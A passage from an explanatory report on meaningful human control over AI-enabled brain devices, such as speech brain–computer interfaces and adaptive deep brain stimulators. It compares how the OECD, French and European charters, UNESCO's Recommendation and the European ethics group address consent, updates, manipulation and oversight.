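# Meaningful human control over AI-enabled neurotechnology: what charters, standards and regulators require

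## Brain devices, the AI inside them, and the idea of meaningful human control

Neurotechnology includes devices and procedures that record, interpret or change the activity of the nervous system. Deep brain stimulators, which send current through electrodes far inside the brain, have eased the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease for about thirty years. Other devices, such as implants that turn a paralysed person's attempts to speak into text, have only recently left the laboratory. Both kinds of device increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI). It finds patterns in brain signals that no clinician could read by eye, and in some stimulators it helps determine when the current rises and falls.

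Anyone who depends on a brain device shares control of it with the doctors who set it up, the company that supplies it and the authorities that allow it. Lawmakers, ethics bodies and standards committees have responded by requiring that people stay in control. Their requirements range from the power to switch the device off to the more demanding idea of "meaningful human control". In practice, what people must be able to do depends on how the device works, and the two main types, brain–computer interfaces and stimulators, work quite differently.

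### From brain signal to word

A brain–computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into commands for a computer or another device. The ISO/IEC standards glossary, *Information technology — Brain-computer interfaces — Vocabulary* (2025), defines it as a direct communication link between the central nervous system and external hardware and software. The sensors can sit on the scalp or inside the skull. Scalp sensors don't require surgery but pick up weaker and noisier signals, as the Council of the European Union's research paper *From vision to reality* (2024) explains.

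Every BCI links a signal, a decoder, an output and some feedback to the user. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes one in enough detail to follow each of these parts. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) had paralysed the participant, a man in his forties, and left his speech very hard to understand. Surgeons placed four small arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls the speech muscles.

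When he tries to speak, amplifiers sample the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second. For each one-millisecond window, a computer records whether the voltage crossed a threshold, which marks the firing of nearby neurons, and how much power the signal carried. Every 80 milliseconds, the decoder, a neural network, converts these measurements into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds of American English, plus silence and a technical blank. Language models then search a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the most likely sequence. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on the man's own can read them out. He can correct the text with his gaze or a cursor, and he rates its accuracy.

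The system thus uses machine learning in two places. The neural network learns from the man's own recordings, and the language models favour probable English, so wrong output usually looks like right output. He rated the sentence "we were to understand or figure out in that moment" incorrect, but a listener could not tell from the words that he had meant something else. Only he knew, so the correction screen provides a large part of whatever control he has.

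He needed it fairly often. Card and colleagues measured word accuracy above 99% when they gave him sentences to copy. Of 183,060 sentences in daily life, he judged 53.3% completely right, corrected another 12.9%, rated 26.1% mostly correct, and rated roughly 8% incorrect without correcting them. About a third therefore kept some error. Part of the gap between the two settings comes from strict marking and from his habit of running several sentences together, which gives each utterance more chances to contain an error.

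The steps in this chain run at very different speeds, and the chance for a person to intervene changes with them.

| Timescale | What happens in the speech interface | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | A computer filters the signal and measures it | Nobody |
| 80 to 240 milliseconds | The network updates its probabilities and words reach the screen | The user, by ceasing the attempt to speak |
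| Seconds | The software recomputes the finished sentence and the user reads it | The user, by correcting it |
| Minutes to a day | Carers connect the hardware, the user calibrates the cursor, the network retrains in the background | The user and carers |
| Months to years | Researchers replace the decoder and the regulator changes the terms of use | Researchers and the regulator |

Background retraining slightly changes the decoder over the course of a day. It is needed because brain signals drift, which Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026), in *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, attribute to shifting electrodes, tissue growth around them, aging hardware and variation in the person's own physiology. Card and colleagues dealt with this drift by letting the network train on new sentences during use. The software trained on roughly two-thirds of them, tested on the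 rest, and adopted a new version only when it scored better on the test. No person approved each change. The participant had some influence over the longer run, since the researchers rebuilt the model from the everyday sentences he had confirmed as correct, along with the copying exercises.

All this comes from one man working with an unusually attentive research team, and it may not hold for other people. Mavrych and colleagues warn that a decoder that performs well in a supervised session may degrade unpredictably at home.

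### Commands and responses

The speech interface is an active BCI, meaning that it works on brain activity the user produces deliberately. *An open-source human-in-the-loop BCI research framework* (Gemborn Nilsson, Tufvesson and colleagues, 2023) gives imagined movement as the classic example. The user pictures moving a hand, the motor areas of the brain respond, and the computer treats that pattern of activity as an instruction.

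A reactive BCI detects the brain's response to a stimulus. In the best-known kind, a speller, letters flash one after another while the user waits for the one she wants. Her brain responds differently to that flash than to the others, and the computer uses the timing of the response to identify the letter. Another kind uses lights that flicker at different rates, and looking at one produces brain waves at the same rate. Passive BCIs monitor states such as tiredness or workload while the person makes no attempt to communicate.

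For user control, active and reactive devices differ in what the user can withhold. An active speech interface that works properly has nothing to decode if the user does not try to speak. It is less clear whether users can withhold a response from a reactive device. *Theoretical Perspective on an Ideomotor Brain-Computer Interface* groups reactive devices with active ones as tools for intentional action because users choose which stimulus to attend to. People do make that choice when spelling out a message, but Gemborn Nilsson and colleagues note that the brain's response can also change when someone merely recognises a kind of stimulus, and people cannot easily decide not to recognise a face or a word. The same technique could therefore reveal an answer that the person did not mean to give.

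### Stimulators with fixed settings and in a closed loop

Stimulators work in the opposite direction, from machine to brain. In conventional deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes, a pulse generator supplies the current, and a clinician programs its settings. The current flows continuously, whatever state the patient is in. According to *The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming*, the settings usually stay largely the same between clinic visits, though patients can turn the strength up or down within a limit. Who controls what is clear, but the treatment is only loosely matched to the patient's changing condition.

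Closed-loop stimulation, which doctors treating Parkinson's disease usually call adaptive, adds a sensor that measures electrical activity around the implant's electrodes, and the implant changes the stimulation in response. In Parkinson's disease the signal is usually beta-band activity, a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second associated with slowness and stiffness. Müller and Rotter (2017), in *Neurotechnology*, explain the appeal with a child on a swing. A kick of the legs speeds the swing up or slows it down depending on its timing, and a pulse of current likewise has different effects depending on what the tissue is doing. Valeriani, Santoro and Ienca (2022), in *The present and future of neural interfaces*, describe an epilepsy implant with an even simpler loop. It monitors brain activity continuously and delivers a small current when it detects the start of a seizure.

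Neither of these needs much AI. A closed loop can follow an explicit rule set by a clinician, such as increasing the current when beta activity rises above a chosen level. Machine learning is used when no single measurement is enough. The review *Freezing of Gait in Parkinson's Disease* cites a study of four patients in which researchers trained a classifier on each person's recordings and used its output to control the stimulation. The speech interface uses a lot of AI but delivers no stimulation.

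(The vocabulary is a nuisance here. Valeriani and colleagues use "open loop" for a BCI that gives its user no feedback, and *Correcting the Brain?* uses it for any device that only records. In discussions of stimulators it usually means stimulation with fixed settings.)

A BCI with feedback also forms a loop, but the user's awareness is part of it. When she sees a wrong word, she tries again. Gemborn Nilsson and colleagues describe this as the user and the system learning to work together. An adaptive stimulator's loop runs through brain tissue and a processor, and the patient may notice nothing until her symptoms change. Rainey (2024), in *An Anticipatory Approach to Ethico-Legal Implications of Future Neurotechnology*, considers an imagined consumer headset that boosts concentration. Its wearer decides to put it on but then has no say in the timing or strength of the stimulation, so Rainey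 calls the control automatic rather than shared. The same applies to a medical implant, except that a clinician has set limits on it in advance.

### A phrase from the weapons debate

The demand for "meaningful" human control arose over weapons. In 2013 a British minister promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But British military doctrine from 2011 had described an armed drone that fires based on its own sensors as only a small technical step away, and as lawful if the system properly assessed the rules of war.

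An early and influential reply was *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. Article 36 argued that the minister's promise excluded very little, because somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so every weapon is under human control in some sense. It asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack, with three requirements: the people responsible must have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects; a human operator must start the attack by a positive action; and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) told British members of parliament that control has to be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

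The phrase "meaningful human control" spread faster than its definition. In *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether the control applied to a whole weapon, its critical functions or a single strike. The same ambiguity can easily arise with an implant, where "the user is in control" might refer to having it fitted, turning it on this morning, or the current flowing at this moment.

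### Tracking and tracing

Most later writers start from the theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. They observed that policymakers and designers agreed on the principle of meaningful human control without knowing which rules or designs followed from it. They turned to the philosophy of free will, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to machines by treating an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

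The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently to match if those reasons or facts had been different, so good results alone are not enough. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but researchers found that it was relying on the snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

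The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

A driver using assisted cruise control wants to get home without hitting anyone. Tracking is satisfied if the car slows for a cyclist and would also have slowed at dusk or in rain. Suppose it would not have slowed at dusk. The engineers know this, but they count on the driver to brake and do not feel answerable for the result. The driver accepts responsibility for the car but believes it can detect everything. Tracing fails because no one involved both understands the car's limits and accepts responsibility for what it does, even though everyone acted in good faith and a human was at the wheel. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same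 split between programmers and military commanders, and call the result a responsibility gap. According to Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, the purpose of the concept, now that it has spread well beyond weapons, is to avoid such gaps.

The theory is hard to apply to brain devices, partly because it requires a system to track relevant human reasons without specifying whose. The reasons of designers, lawmakers or policymakers can qualify, so a stimulator that faithfully carried out the intentions of its manufacturer or a clinician might count as being under meaningful human control regardless of what the patient wants. The word "relevant" is supposed to prevent this, but the two philosophers concede that people with different values will apply it differently. They also say that a system can meet the theory's conditions without being good. For example, a commander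 who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of the weapon and is guilty.

The other strain goes deeper, because a stimulator acts on the organ with which its user weighs reasons. A word decoder can put the wrong sentence on a screen, but it doesn't change what the user thinks of that sentence. Fischer and Ravizza's examples of people who lack control over their actions include those whose brains someone has directly manipulated. Müller and Rotter retell a case from the medical ethicist Walter Glannon, in which a Parkinson's patient became manic under stimulation. His family no longer recognised him and he could not live alone, yet he felt happier than before. Tracking requires a device to follow a person's reasons, but here the device had changed them, so it is unclear whether his doctors should go by what he wanted with the stimulator on or with it off.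 Müller and Rotter stress that such extreme cases are very rare.

### In, on or out of the loop

Most regulation requires human oversight, a more modest standard than meaningful human control. Oversight means arrangements that let a person monitor, interpret, override or stop an AI system. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. Engineers and lawyers often sort these arrangements by the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after someone approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while someone watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, it acts without approval or supervision.

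A person can hold the position these labels describe without having much control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an operator whose whole job is to push a button when a light comes on. He is in the loop but lacks the information and options that would make his consent meaningful. A carer who accepts every prompt on a device's screen is in much the same situation.

Whether control can be meaningful with nobody in the loop is disputed. Some critics of autonomous weapons say an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others reply that careful planning by the commander is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second group in principle, since people can control things from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that commanders today understand the machines well enough.

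If meaningful control required a positive human action before every change in output, as Article 36 required before every attack, no closed-loop stimulator could meet the standard. These devices are designed to act faster and more often than a patient or doctor could. The Delft account allows them, provided that the loop responds to the right reasons and someone who understands it is accountable for it. This account seems to fit medicine better, because a patient can agree in advance to a range of automatic adjustments, whereas a target in war cannot give such consent. But control then depends on how well the clinician chose the limits beforehand and how well the patient understood them.

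### Five parties and six questions

At least five parties may hold some of that control. The user starts and stops the device, or produces the signals it decodes. The clinician selects settings and limits. Most descriptions of the technology understate the role of carers. The man in the speech study could not use his interface until someone had connected it, which took about 20 minutes a day. The manufacturer, or the research team in a trial, writes the software and decides when to replace it. The regulator decides who may do what. In the speech study, a researcher had to be present until day 281, when a change to the American regulator's terms for the trial let trained carers take over. Card and colleagues report that his use then rose from an average of 3.7 hours on the days he used the interface to 9.5 hours a day.

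Because control is spread out like this, the answer to "Is a human in control?" is almost always yes. Six narrower questions make it possible to compare a charter with a statute, or either with an implant.

1. Who controls? The answer should name a party. "A human" could mean the patient or an engineer she will never meet.
2. Which decision? Agreeing to surgery, choosing a treatment range, sending a sentence and changing the current are separate decisions, and different people may make them.
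3. How fast? A safeguard that takes a person two seconds to use is good for a sentence on a screen. It is no use against a pulse that has already reached the brain.
4. With what information? The speech user sees every word before he corrects it. A patient with an adaptive stimulator may have only her symptoms to go by, and a clinician may have a recording from weeks ago.
5. By what means of stopping? The user of a cursor can switch it off with a glance. Patients can also switch off many stimulators, but then the symptoms may return, so an off switch is a harsher remedy than a way to pause the automatic adjustments or return to fixed settings.
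6. Who answers for the result? This is the tracing condition in everyday words, and opinion on it is divided. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, a journal editorial, describes a German survey in which respondents strongly supported holding BCI users responsible for what they do through the device. Users themselves, in another study by the same researchers, tended to deny responsibility when an action failed or did harm.

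## The European and French neurotechnology charters

A neurotechnology charter is a list of voluntary promises by companies, laboratories, patient groups and others about how they develop and use brain devices. France presented one in November 2022. The European Brain Council, a Brussels non-profit whose members include scientific societies, patient organisations and industry partners, published another in April 2025. Both build on a 2019 OECD recommendation. None of the three is binding, but some of the promises are unusually specific. For example, signatories to the European charter agree to get the user's consent before updating a device.

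### From the OECD to Paris and Brussels

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* (2019) followed five years of consultation with officials, researchers, companies and civil society. Its nine principles address matters such as safety, access, brain data and misuse. It defines autonomy as "the freedom to make one's own choices" and cognitive liberty as "the right to mental self-determination". It says governments and innovators should prevent activities that deliberately undermine people's freedom to decide, for instance by manipulating brain states. Its declared purpose is innovation for health, so it gives consumer products little attention.

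The OECD can't compel anyone to follow this, but it checks on progress. A committee had to report to the OECD's council within five years, and must do so at least every ten years after that. Laura Kreiling, an OECD policy analyst, described the 2024 reporting round at a Brussels event that the European Brain Council (2026) summarised. She said governments had mostly acted through policies and seldom through new laws, and that AI had overshadowed neurotechnology in their discussions.

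The French charter is one such policy, written by the research ministry with companies, public researchers and associations. The Agence de la biomédecine, the state agency that also oversees transplants and fertility treatment, has run it since January 2025. Investors, clinicians and public authorities can sign too. In a talk, *Neurotechnologies et bioéthique*, Hadhemi Kaddour Robin (2025), who leads neuroscience projects at the agency, described signing as a commitment with no payment in return and no control by the authorities. A committee of eight experts meets every month. According to the agency's web page, *Charter for the responsible development of neurotechnologies* (2025), the committee assesses how the commitments are working and suggests adjustments. Neither description includes a power to inspect or expel signatories.

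Work on the *European Charter for the Responsible Development of Neurotechnologies* began in February 2024. The European Brain Council set up a task force and held a public consultation, open until 8 December 2024 (European Brain Council, 2024). Twelve people signed the charter as authors, including staff of two companies (SynSense and INBRAIN Neuroelectronics), the head of a federation of neurological patients' associations and a European Commission official. Two of the twelve, Pascal Maigne and Hervé Chneiweiss, also sit on the French committee, which helps explain why many clauses in the two charters match almost word for word. The European charter mentions feedback from "various age groups and stakeholder categories" but does not state how many people replied or what changed as a result.

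Any organisation that signs either charter takes on all of its commitments, whatever the organisation's role. A patients' association and an implant maker both promise to act against abusive manipulation of the brain, though only the implant maker writes the software. The charters therefore do not specify who controls a device. The commitments also vary considerably in strength. Signatories of the European charter must "ensure" some things and use "best available practices" for others, but need only "consider" including a user in the research or production team.

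### What signatories promise about control

The European Charter is the longest of the three texts and goes furthest on implants.

| Subject | OECD Recommendation | French charter | European Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Adequate to protect autonomy; placed under data protection | Better information and terms before data collection | Covers the device and its effects as well as data |
| Updates | Nothing | Nothing | Explicit opt-in for software and hardware |
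| Reversible implants | Nothing | "All available means" | "Best available practices" |
| Lifelong functioning | Nothing beyond long-term safety monitoring | Nothing | Someone must take responsibility |
| Manipulation | Prevent deliberate interference with freedom to decide | Oppose abusive manipulation | Prevent abusive manipulation |
| Algorithms | Nothing specific | Transparency about use "and even their content" | Transparency about inputs, outputs and intentions |
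| Traceable medical acts | Yes | Nothing | Nothing |
| Human oversight of AI | Nothing specific | Nothing | Only through the EU AI Act |

The European Charter puts consent first, while the French charter covers it mainly in its section on brain data. That suits a device that records, but a patient with a stimulator also needs to know how the current may affect her mood or movement. European signatories therefore promise to explain in plain language how the device interacts with the nervous system and what secondary effects it may have.

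All of that happens before use. In December 2025 the Agence de la biomédecine held a workshop on the French charter, with patients, clinicians and researchers among the speakers. The proceedings record broad support for treating consent as a continuing process, in which a person can revise or withdraw it, and a complaint that in practice it is often just a signature. Both charters recognise a right to refuse non-consensual manipulation of one's brain, but neither includes a commitment about what happens when a user who agreed to an implant changes her mind.

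The opt-in for updates comes closest to continuing consent. Signatories must present changes in software or hardware accurately and understandably, and must obtain the user's informed and explicit agreement to them. This commitment is listed under the protection of neural data, but it would fit better under safety, because a new stimulation algorithm can change how a person feels while collecting the same data as the old one.

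The Charter also doesn't define "update", which is a problem for any device that learns. The speech interface in Card and colleagues' study retrained itself in the background. If every new version counts as an update, the user would face requests for permission all day. If none does, the software that chooses his words can change without his agreement. A workable reading would be that he consents once to a limited kind of automatic retraining, and again when someone replaces the decoder, but the Charter doesn't make that distinction. It also doesn't give a user who declines an update the right to keep the old version running.

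Reversibility is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that the user can stop the stimulation, that a surgeon can remove the implant, or that the brain returns to its earlier state. The French signatories also promise to avoid "adverse carryover effects", which suggests the third meaning, the hardest to guarantee.

The European charter includes this commitment: "Ensure responsibility is taken for the life-long functioning of neural implants and prostheses." It doesn't specify who takes that responsibility. Related commitments on repair, spare parts and technical information, which have no equivalent in the French charter, would help a hospital keep an abandoned device working. The workshop proceedings describe start-ups that went into liquidation despite strong clinical interest in their products, because they could not find a way to fund a medical device over the long term. A company's promise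 of lifelong support is of little use after its liquidation unless someone else has agreed to take over. Chneiweiss argued at the 2026 Brussels event that responsible development has to address what happens if the device or the company fails.

The scope of the ban on manipulation depends almost entirely on the word "abusive", because every deep brain stimulator manipulates what the Charter calls neural states, defined as "temporarily stable regional brain activity patterns". An adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease is built to do so. The glossary defines "abusive" as bad or wrong use, especially for the advantage of the technology provider. This covers a headset that nudges its wearer towards a purchase. It does not help much with Müller and Rotter's manic patient, since nobody was taking advantage of him, and the Charter gives his doctors no guidance on which of his wishes to follow.

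The European preamble also recognises a right to "inviolability of thought in non-life-threatening situations", which implies that someone may override the right when life is at stake. This exception could have good uses, such as stimulation during a severe seizure, but the Charter does not specify who would decide or whether the patient could rule it out in advance. The French preamble has no such exception, and it keeps the OECD's term "cognitive liberty", which the European Charter drops.

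Signatories of the European charter promise transparency about the "inputs, outputs and intentions of algorithms". Algorithms don't have intentions, so the clause presumably refers to what their designers built them to do. For the speech interface, that would mean telling the user that the software favours probable English, but not how likely a given sentence is to be wrong. The French wording, "and even their content", could cover the code. Publishing a neural network's code and parameters would help outside experts more than the user.

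Neither charter commits to giving the user an off switch, a veto, or a way to pause automatic adjustments. Under the OECD's principles, people should be able to trace "medical acts in which neurotechnology is used". This element comes close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, but both charters leave it out. A record of who set a stimulator's limits, and when, would be a first step towards holding someone to account for the result.

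### Human oversight by cross-reference

The European Charter's section on "Establishment of mechanisms for oversight and monitoring" covers recording adverse events, providing redress for users, managing risk and helping regulators anticipate misuse. These are ways for institutions to watch over a technology, mostly after the fact, and the OECD also uses "oversight" in this sense. No commitment in the Charter separately requires that a person be able to monitor, override or stop an AI system while it is working.

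The Charter covers human oversight in that sense only by reference to the EU AI Act. Signatories must comply with the Act's high-risk obligations, which the Charter cites as "art. 6 and subsequent", when AI-based neurotechnology is part of a medical device or toy, or is used in biometrics, education, employment or justice. These obligations include the Article 14 duty to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them.

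This adds nothing for makers of medical implants, because the Act's duties apply to them whether or not they sign the Charter. A headset bought to improve sleep or concentration at home may fall outside every setting on the list. The European Brain Council wrote the Charter partly because consumer devices "often lack appropriate oversight", yet for many of them its text contains no duty of human oversight. Makers who sign would still be honour-bound to keep its promises on consent, updates and manipulation.

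The heading of the oversight section cites compliance with Annexes I and II of the Act, but the reference to Annex II is probably a mistake. In the Act as adopted in 2024, Annex II lists serious crimes, such as terrorism, murder and human trafficking, for which police may use live facial recognition to find suspects in public places. This has nothing to do with overseeing a brain device. Annex I is more relevant. It lists EU product-safety laws, including those on medical devices and toys, and helps determine which products count as high-risk. One of the listed laws is the Medical Devices Regulation, which has its own rules on reporting incidents.

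The heading of the Charter's section on manipulation also omits a relevant provision, Article 5(1)(b) of the Act, which bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The introduction cites this ban, but the heading cites only points (a), (c), (d) and (f), although people who depend on an implant are an obvious group to protect from exploitation. These may be drafting slips, but they would mislead a company relying on the Charter as a guide to its legal duties.

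### The argument over voluntary rules

The European Brain Council favors a charter mainly because its members can adopt and revise one quickly, without waiting for a legislature. A charter can also apply across borders, and it brings together people who might oppose each other over regulation. At the 2026 event, Maigne added that wide participation gives a charter legitimacy. He, Chneiweiss and UNESCO's Dafna Feinholz presented voluntary rules as a complement to law.

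The European Charter took about fourteen months, which is quick compared with EU legislation. Charters can also be revised quickly, but the Agence de la biomédecine's *French charter for the responsible development of neurotechnologies* (2026), updated in May of that year, contains the same commitments as the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *French charter for the responsible development of neurotechnologies* (2023). By then the European Charter, which has clauses on updates and lifelong functioning, had been public for a year, and one of its authors worked at the Agence.

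A better argument, in my reading of the evidence, is about where the law is thin.

 The French workshop heard that keeping a digital medical device on the market can cost several million euros a year, and that this pushes some companies towards wellness products, where the requirements are lighter. Virginia Mahieu of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, told the 2026 event that consumer firms make up about 60% of the nearly 300 neurotechnology companies it had analysed. Half of the companies examined did not disclose in their terms and conditions that their products lacked medical certification. Mahieu, Bernáez Timón and Swieboda (2026), in *Towards an EU Neurotechnology Strategy*, call policy action by the EU institutions "thin" and count almost no EU rules specific to neurotechnology. For a consumer headset, a charter may be the only text that deals with the brain as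 such. (Mahieu contributed to the European Charter, so this isn't an outsider's endorsement.)

Nobody enforces these promises, a weakness that the people who run the French charter largely acknowledge. Their workshop proceedings describe both charters as useful for building shared values but insufficient to govern the whole field, because they are voluntary and not binding. Companies that expect to keep the promises anyway have the least to lose by signing, and a firm whose business depends on nudging its users can decline to sign. If a signatory breaks its word, the main consequence is damage to its reputation, and only if somebody notices.

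Consumer law may give some of the promises more force. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company that advertises that it follows a code of conduct can be guilty of misleading consumers if it breaks one of the code's firm, verifiable commitments. The opt-in for updates might qualify, since anyone can check whether a device installs new software without the user's consent, but a commitment to "best available practices" would be much harder to verify.

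Evidence of uptake is modest. Kaddour Robin's slides from October 2025, nearly three years after the launch, give the number of French signatories as 42 in one place and 43 in another. On the European side, EBRAINS, a research infrastructure for brain science, has endorsed the Charter, and its ethics committee has published a public guide to brain data that follows the Charter's principles (EBRAINS, *New ‘Mind Your Mind’ Guide to Protecting Brain Data Published*, 2026). Chneiweiss chairs that committee, so this support is not fully independent. The signatures and the guide are evidence that organisations approve of the principles, but not that any company has redesigned a device or given its users a new choice.

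The workshop participants suggested labels or ethical audits based on the French charter, and the European Brain Council is already developing a label, the Seal of Responsible Neurotechnology. It would let organisations show that they follow the European Charter, in addition to obtaining the approvals the law requires. In its report on the April 2026 event, the council described a pilot as under way, but on its page introducing the seal it described a closed trial with selected organisations that "will launch shortly". The trial is meant to test the criteria and the assessment method. Assessors would have to settle questions the Charter leaves open, such as whether a decoder's overnight retraining counts as an update and who must keep an implant working after its maker closes. They would also need some independence from the companies they assess, because the council, which wrote the Charter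 and would award the seal, has industry partners among its members.

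## UNESCO's Recommendation and the European ethics group's advice on neuro-AI

Companies can decline to sign a charter but must obey the law, so UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, addressed governments. In November 2025 its member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which emphasises each person's freedom to refuse a brain device or stop using one. In autumn 2026, the European Commission's ethics panel urged regulators to look also at the data and AI models behind the devices. RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, in a study published that autumn, urged them to look at how people use the devices.

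### What UNESCO asks of governments

The Recommendation followed two years of consultation and negotiation. A January 2026 brochure by the Canadian, German and British national commissions for UNESCO presents it as the first global standard in the field. It isn't binding, but lawyers at the firm Covington think it could become a starting point for binding laws. On the firm's blog, Inside Privacy, they cite one precedent, UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI, which partly inspired the EU's AI Act. They add that it isn't yet clear how far governments will act on the new text.

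On freedom of thought, Covington's lawyers report a right to choose "at any time" whether to use neurotechnology or be subject to it. That wording goes further than the European and French charters. Consent must be free and informed. The brochure also bans explicit and implicit coercion. A school that orders pupils to wear EEG headbands, which record brain activity from the scalp, coerces them explicitly. If all the other pupils choose to wear one, the pressure on the remaining child is implicit.

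Governments should ensure that consumer devices with neural sensors, such as smart earbuds or extended-reality glasses, have a simple way to opt out. Presumably someone could then keep listening to music on the earbuds with the sensor off.

The workplace rules are stricter. Employers must consult workers and decide jointly with them before introducing neurotechnology. Each worker must actively opt in and can opt out at any time. Employers may not collect neural data outside working hours or for purposes the workers haven't agreed to. Monitoring truck drivers for fatigue, which the UNESCO brochure lists as a possible benefit, is a hard case. A driver who often works exhausted could refuse voluntary monitoring and put other people on the road at risk, but compulsory monitoring would force every driver to let an employer monitor their brain activity. The brochure calls for "strictly voluntary"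 use and mentions no exception for safety, so it favors the driver's freedom to refuse.

The brochure has less to offer patients. Its medical section is mostly about research funding, fair access and brain data, for which governments might require an explicit opt-in or another legal basis, except in life-threatening emergencies. But a patient who withdraws from deep brain stimulation has a bigger problem than her data, because her symptoms may return and the electrodes are still in her head. Neither the brochure nor the legal summary mentions a right to have an implant removed, to keep it supported, or to switch from automatic adjustment back to fixed settings.

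The two accounts differ on manipulation. According to Inside Privacy, governments should prohibit the manipulative use of neural data in recommender systems (the software that picks the next video or product), prohibit the use of neurotechnology for marketing during sleep, and restrict the use of neural data for "nudging". The brochure says only that governments should "address" the questions these practices raise, which a government could do by commissioning a report, without restricting the practices. Even so, it names the practices, which gives regulators more specific guidance than the European Charter's ban on "abusive" manipulation. The brochure also lists "closed-loop environments" without defining them, though its section on consumer products describes virtual worlds that respond to a player's neural signals.

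On enhancement, meaning use beyond medical need, Covington's lawyers report three requests to governments:

- Prohibit direct or indirect pressure on people to enhance themselves.
- Prohibit enhancement that undermines human dignity, identity or equal opportunity.
- Publish guidance on which applications are acceptable, which are off limits, and which need strict conditions and oversight.

The brochure adds that healthy children should not use neurotechnology to improve their performance. The word "identity" will be difficult to apply. Müller and Rotter's manic patient liked the person he became under stimulation. He was receiving treatment, but a healthy user could react the same way, and somebody would then have to decide whether the device had undermined her identity or she had simply changed.

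In a report dated 27 August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further, recommending that states prohibit compulsory or coercive neurotechnology in the administration of justice. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) lists brain-based lie detection, software said to read thoughts or memories, and devices that alter brain activity among the uses he meant. Any other use in the justice system would need consent that the person can revoke. Guterres's report isn't binding either.

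### Stopping a device and controlling its AI

"Humans have to be in the loop," Dafna Feinholz of UNESCO told UN News around the time of the vote. Lennon's *Mind over machine* also quotes her as saying that people need to know they can stop using these tools if they wish. However, neither the brochure nor the legal summary lists a human in the loop among the Recommendation's requirements.

Feinholz was also using the phrase more loosely than engineers do. She discussed transparency, redress and compensation, and compared neurotechnology to a restaurant, where a diner who falls ill after a meal can complain to the owner without knowing how to cook. Her comparison covers accountability after harm, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition would also require someone who designs or operates the technology to understand how it works.

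On these accounts, the Recommendation lets people decide for themselves whether to be exposed to a device, but it has little bearing on what happens during use. A right to withdraw doesn't help the man with the speech interface correct a wrong sentence, and it doesn't let a patient with an adaptive stimulator pause only the automatic adjustments.

In the two accounts, oversight is mostly a job for institutions. Governments should set up a mechanism to check that neurotechnology in schools serves pupils' development and doesn't make them dependent or less skilled. In health care, they should monitor physical and mental effects and improve the reporting of harm. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI includes a principle of human oversight, so a government that followed both texts could require more. UNESCO has also promised governments a method for ethical impact assessment, which assessors could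 use to ask who can override a device and how quickly.

### The infrastructure behind the device

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) gives the European Commission independent ethics advice. On 8 September 2026 it published the Ethics Advice Mechanism's statement *Governing neuro-AI*. "Neuro-AI" means systems that combine AI with neurotechnology to monitor, interpret or interact with brain activity and thinking. Horizon Magazine's *The AI revolution reaching inside the brain* gives a medical example that is still some way off. Viktor Jirsa, a neuroscientist at Aix-Marseille University, wants doctors to have a personalised computer model of a patient's brain so that a surgeon could rehearse an operation on it.

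The EGE is mainly worried about advanced neuro-AI infrastructures, which it defines as "the integrated systems of hardware, software and associated practices" that collect, process and reuse brain data to create, deploy and manage AI applications. The definition includes data pipelines, AI models, cloud services, business practices and institutional arrangements as well as devices.

The EGE argues that these infrastructures pose a different problem from the one data protection was meant to solve. Data protection law mostly governs what an organisation may do with information about a particular person. Neuro-AI systems could infer mental states that someone has not expressed, adapt to her reactions, tailor their influence to her and shape her thinking through continuous feedback. The EGE also regards the infrastructures as the product of political, economic and moral choices that individuals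 do not make by giving consent.

Suppose a headset company gets valid consent from 100,000 customers and trains a model of attention on their recordings. An employer then uses the model to rank job applicants, who have each signed a consent form. No recordings have leaked, but the applicants depend on a measure of attention that the company chose and that they can't inspect or challenge. Better privacy for the customers wouldn't help the applicants.

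LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* describes an October 2026 paper that recommends ways to protect brain data while still letting researchers and companies use it. Two OECD policy groups developed the paper, one made up of data protection officials and other digital experts and the other mostly of neurotechnology specialists.

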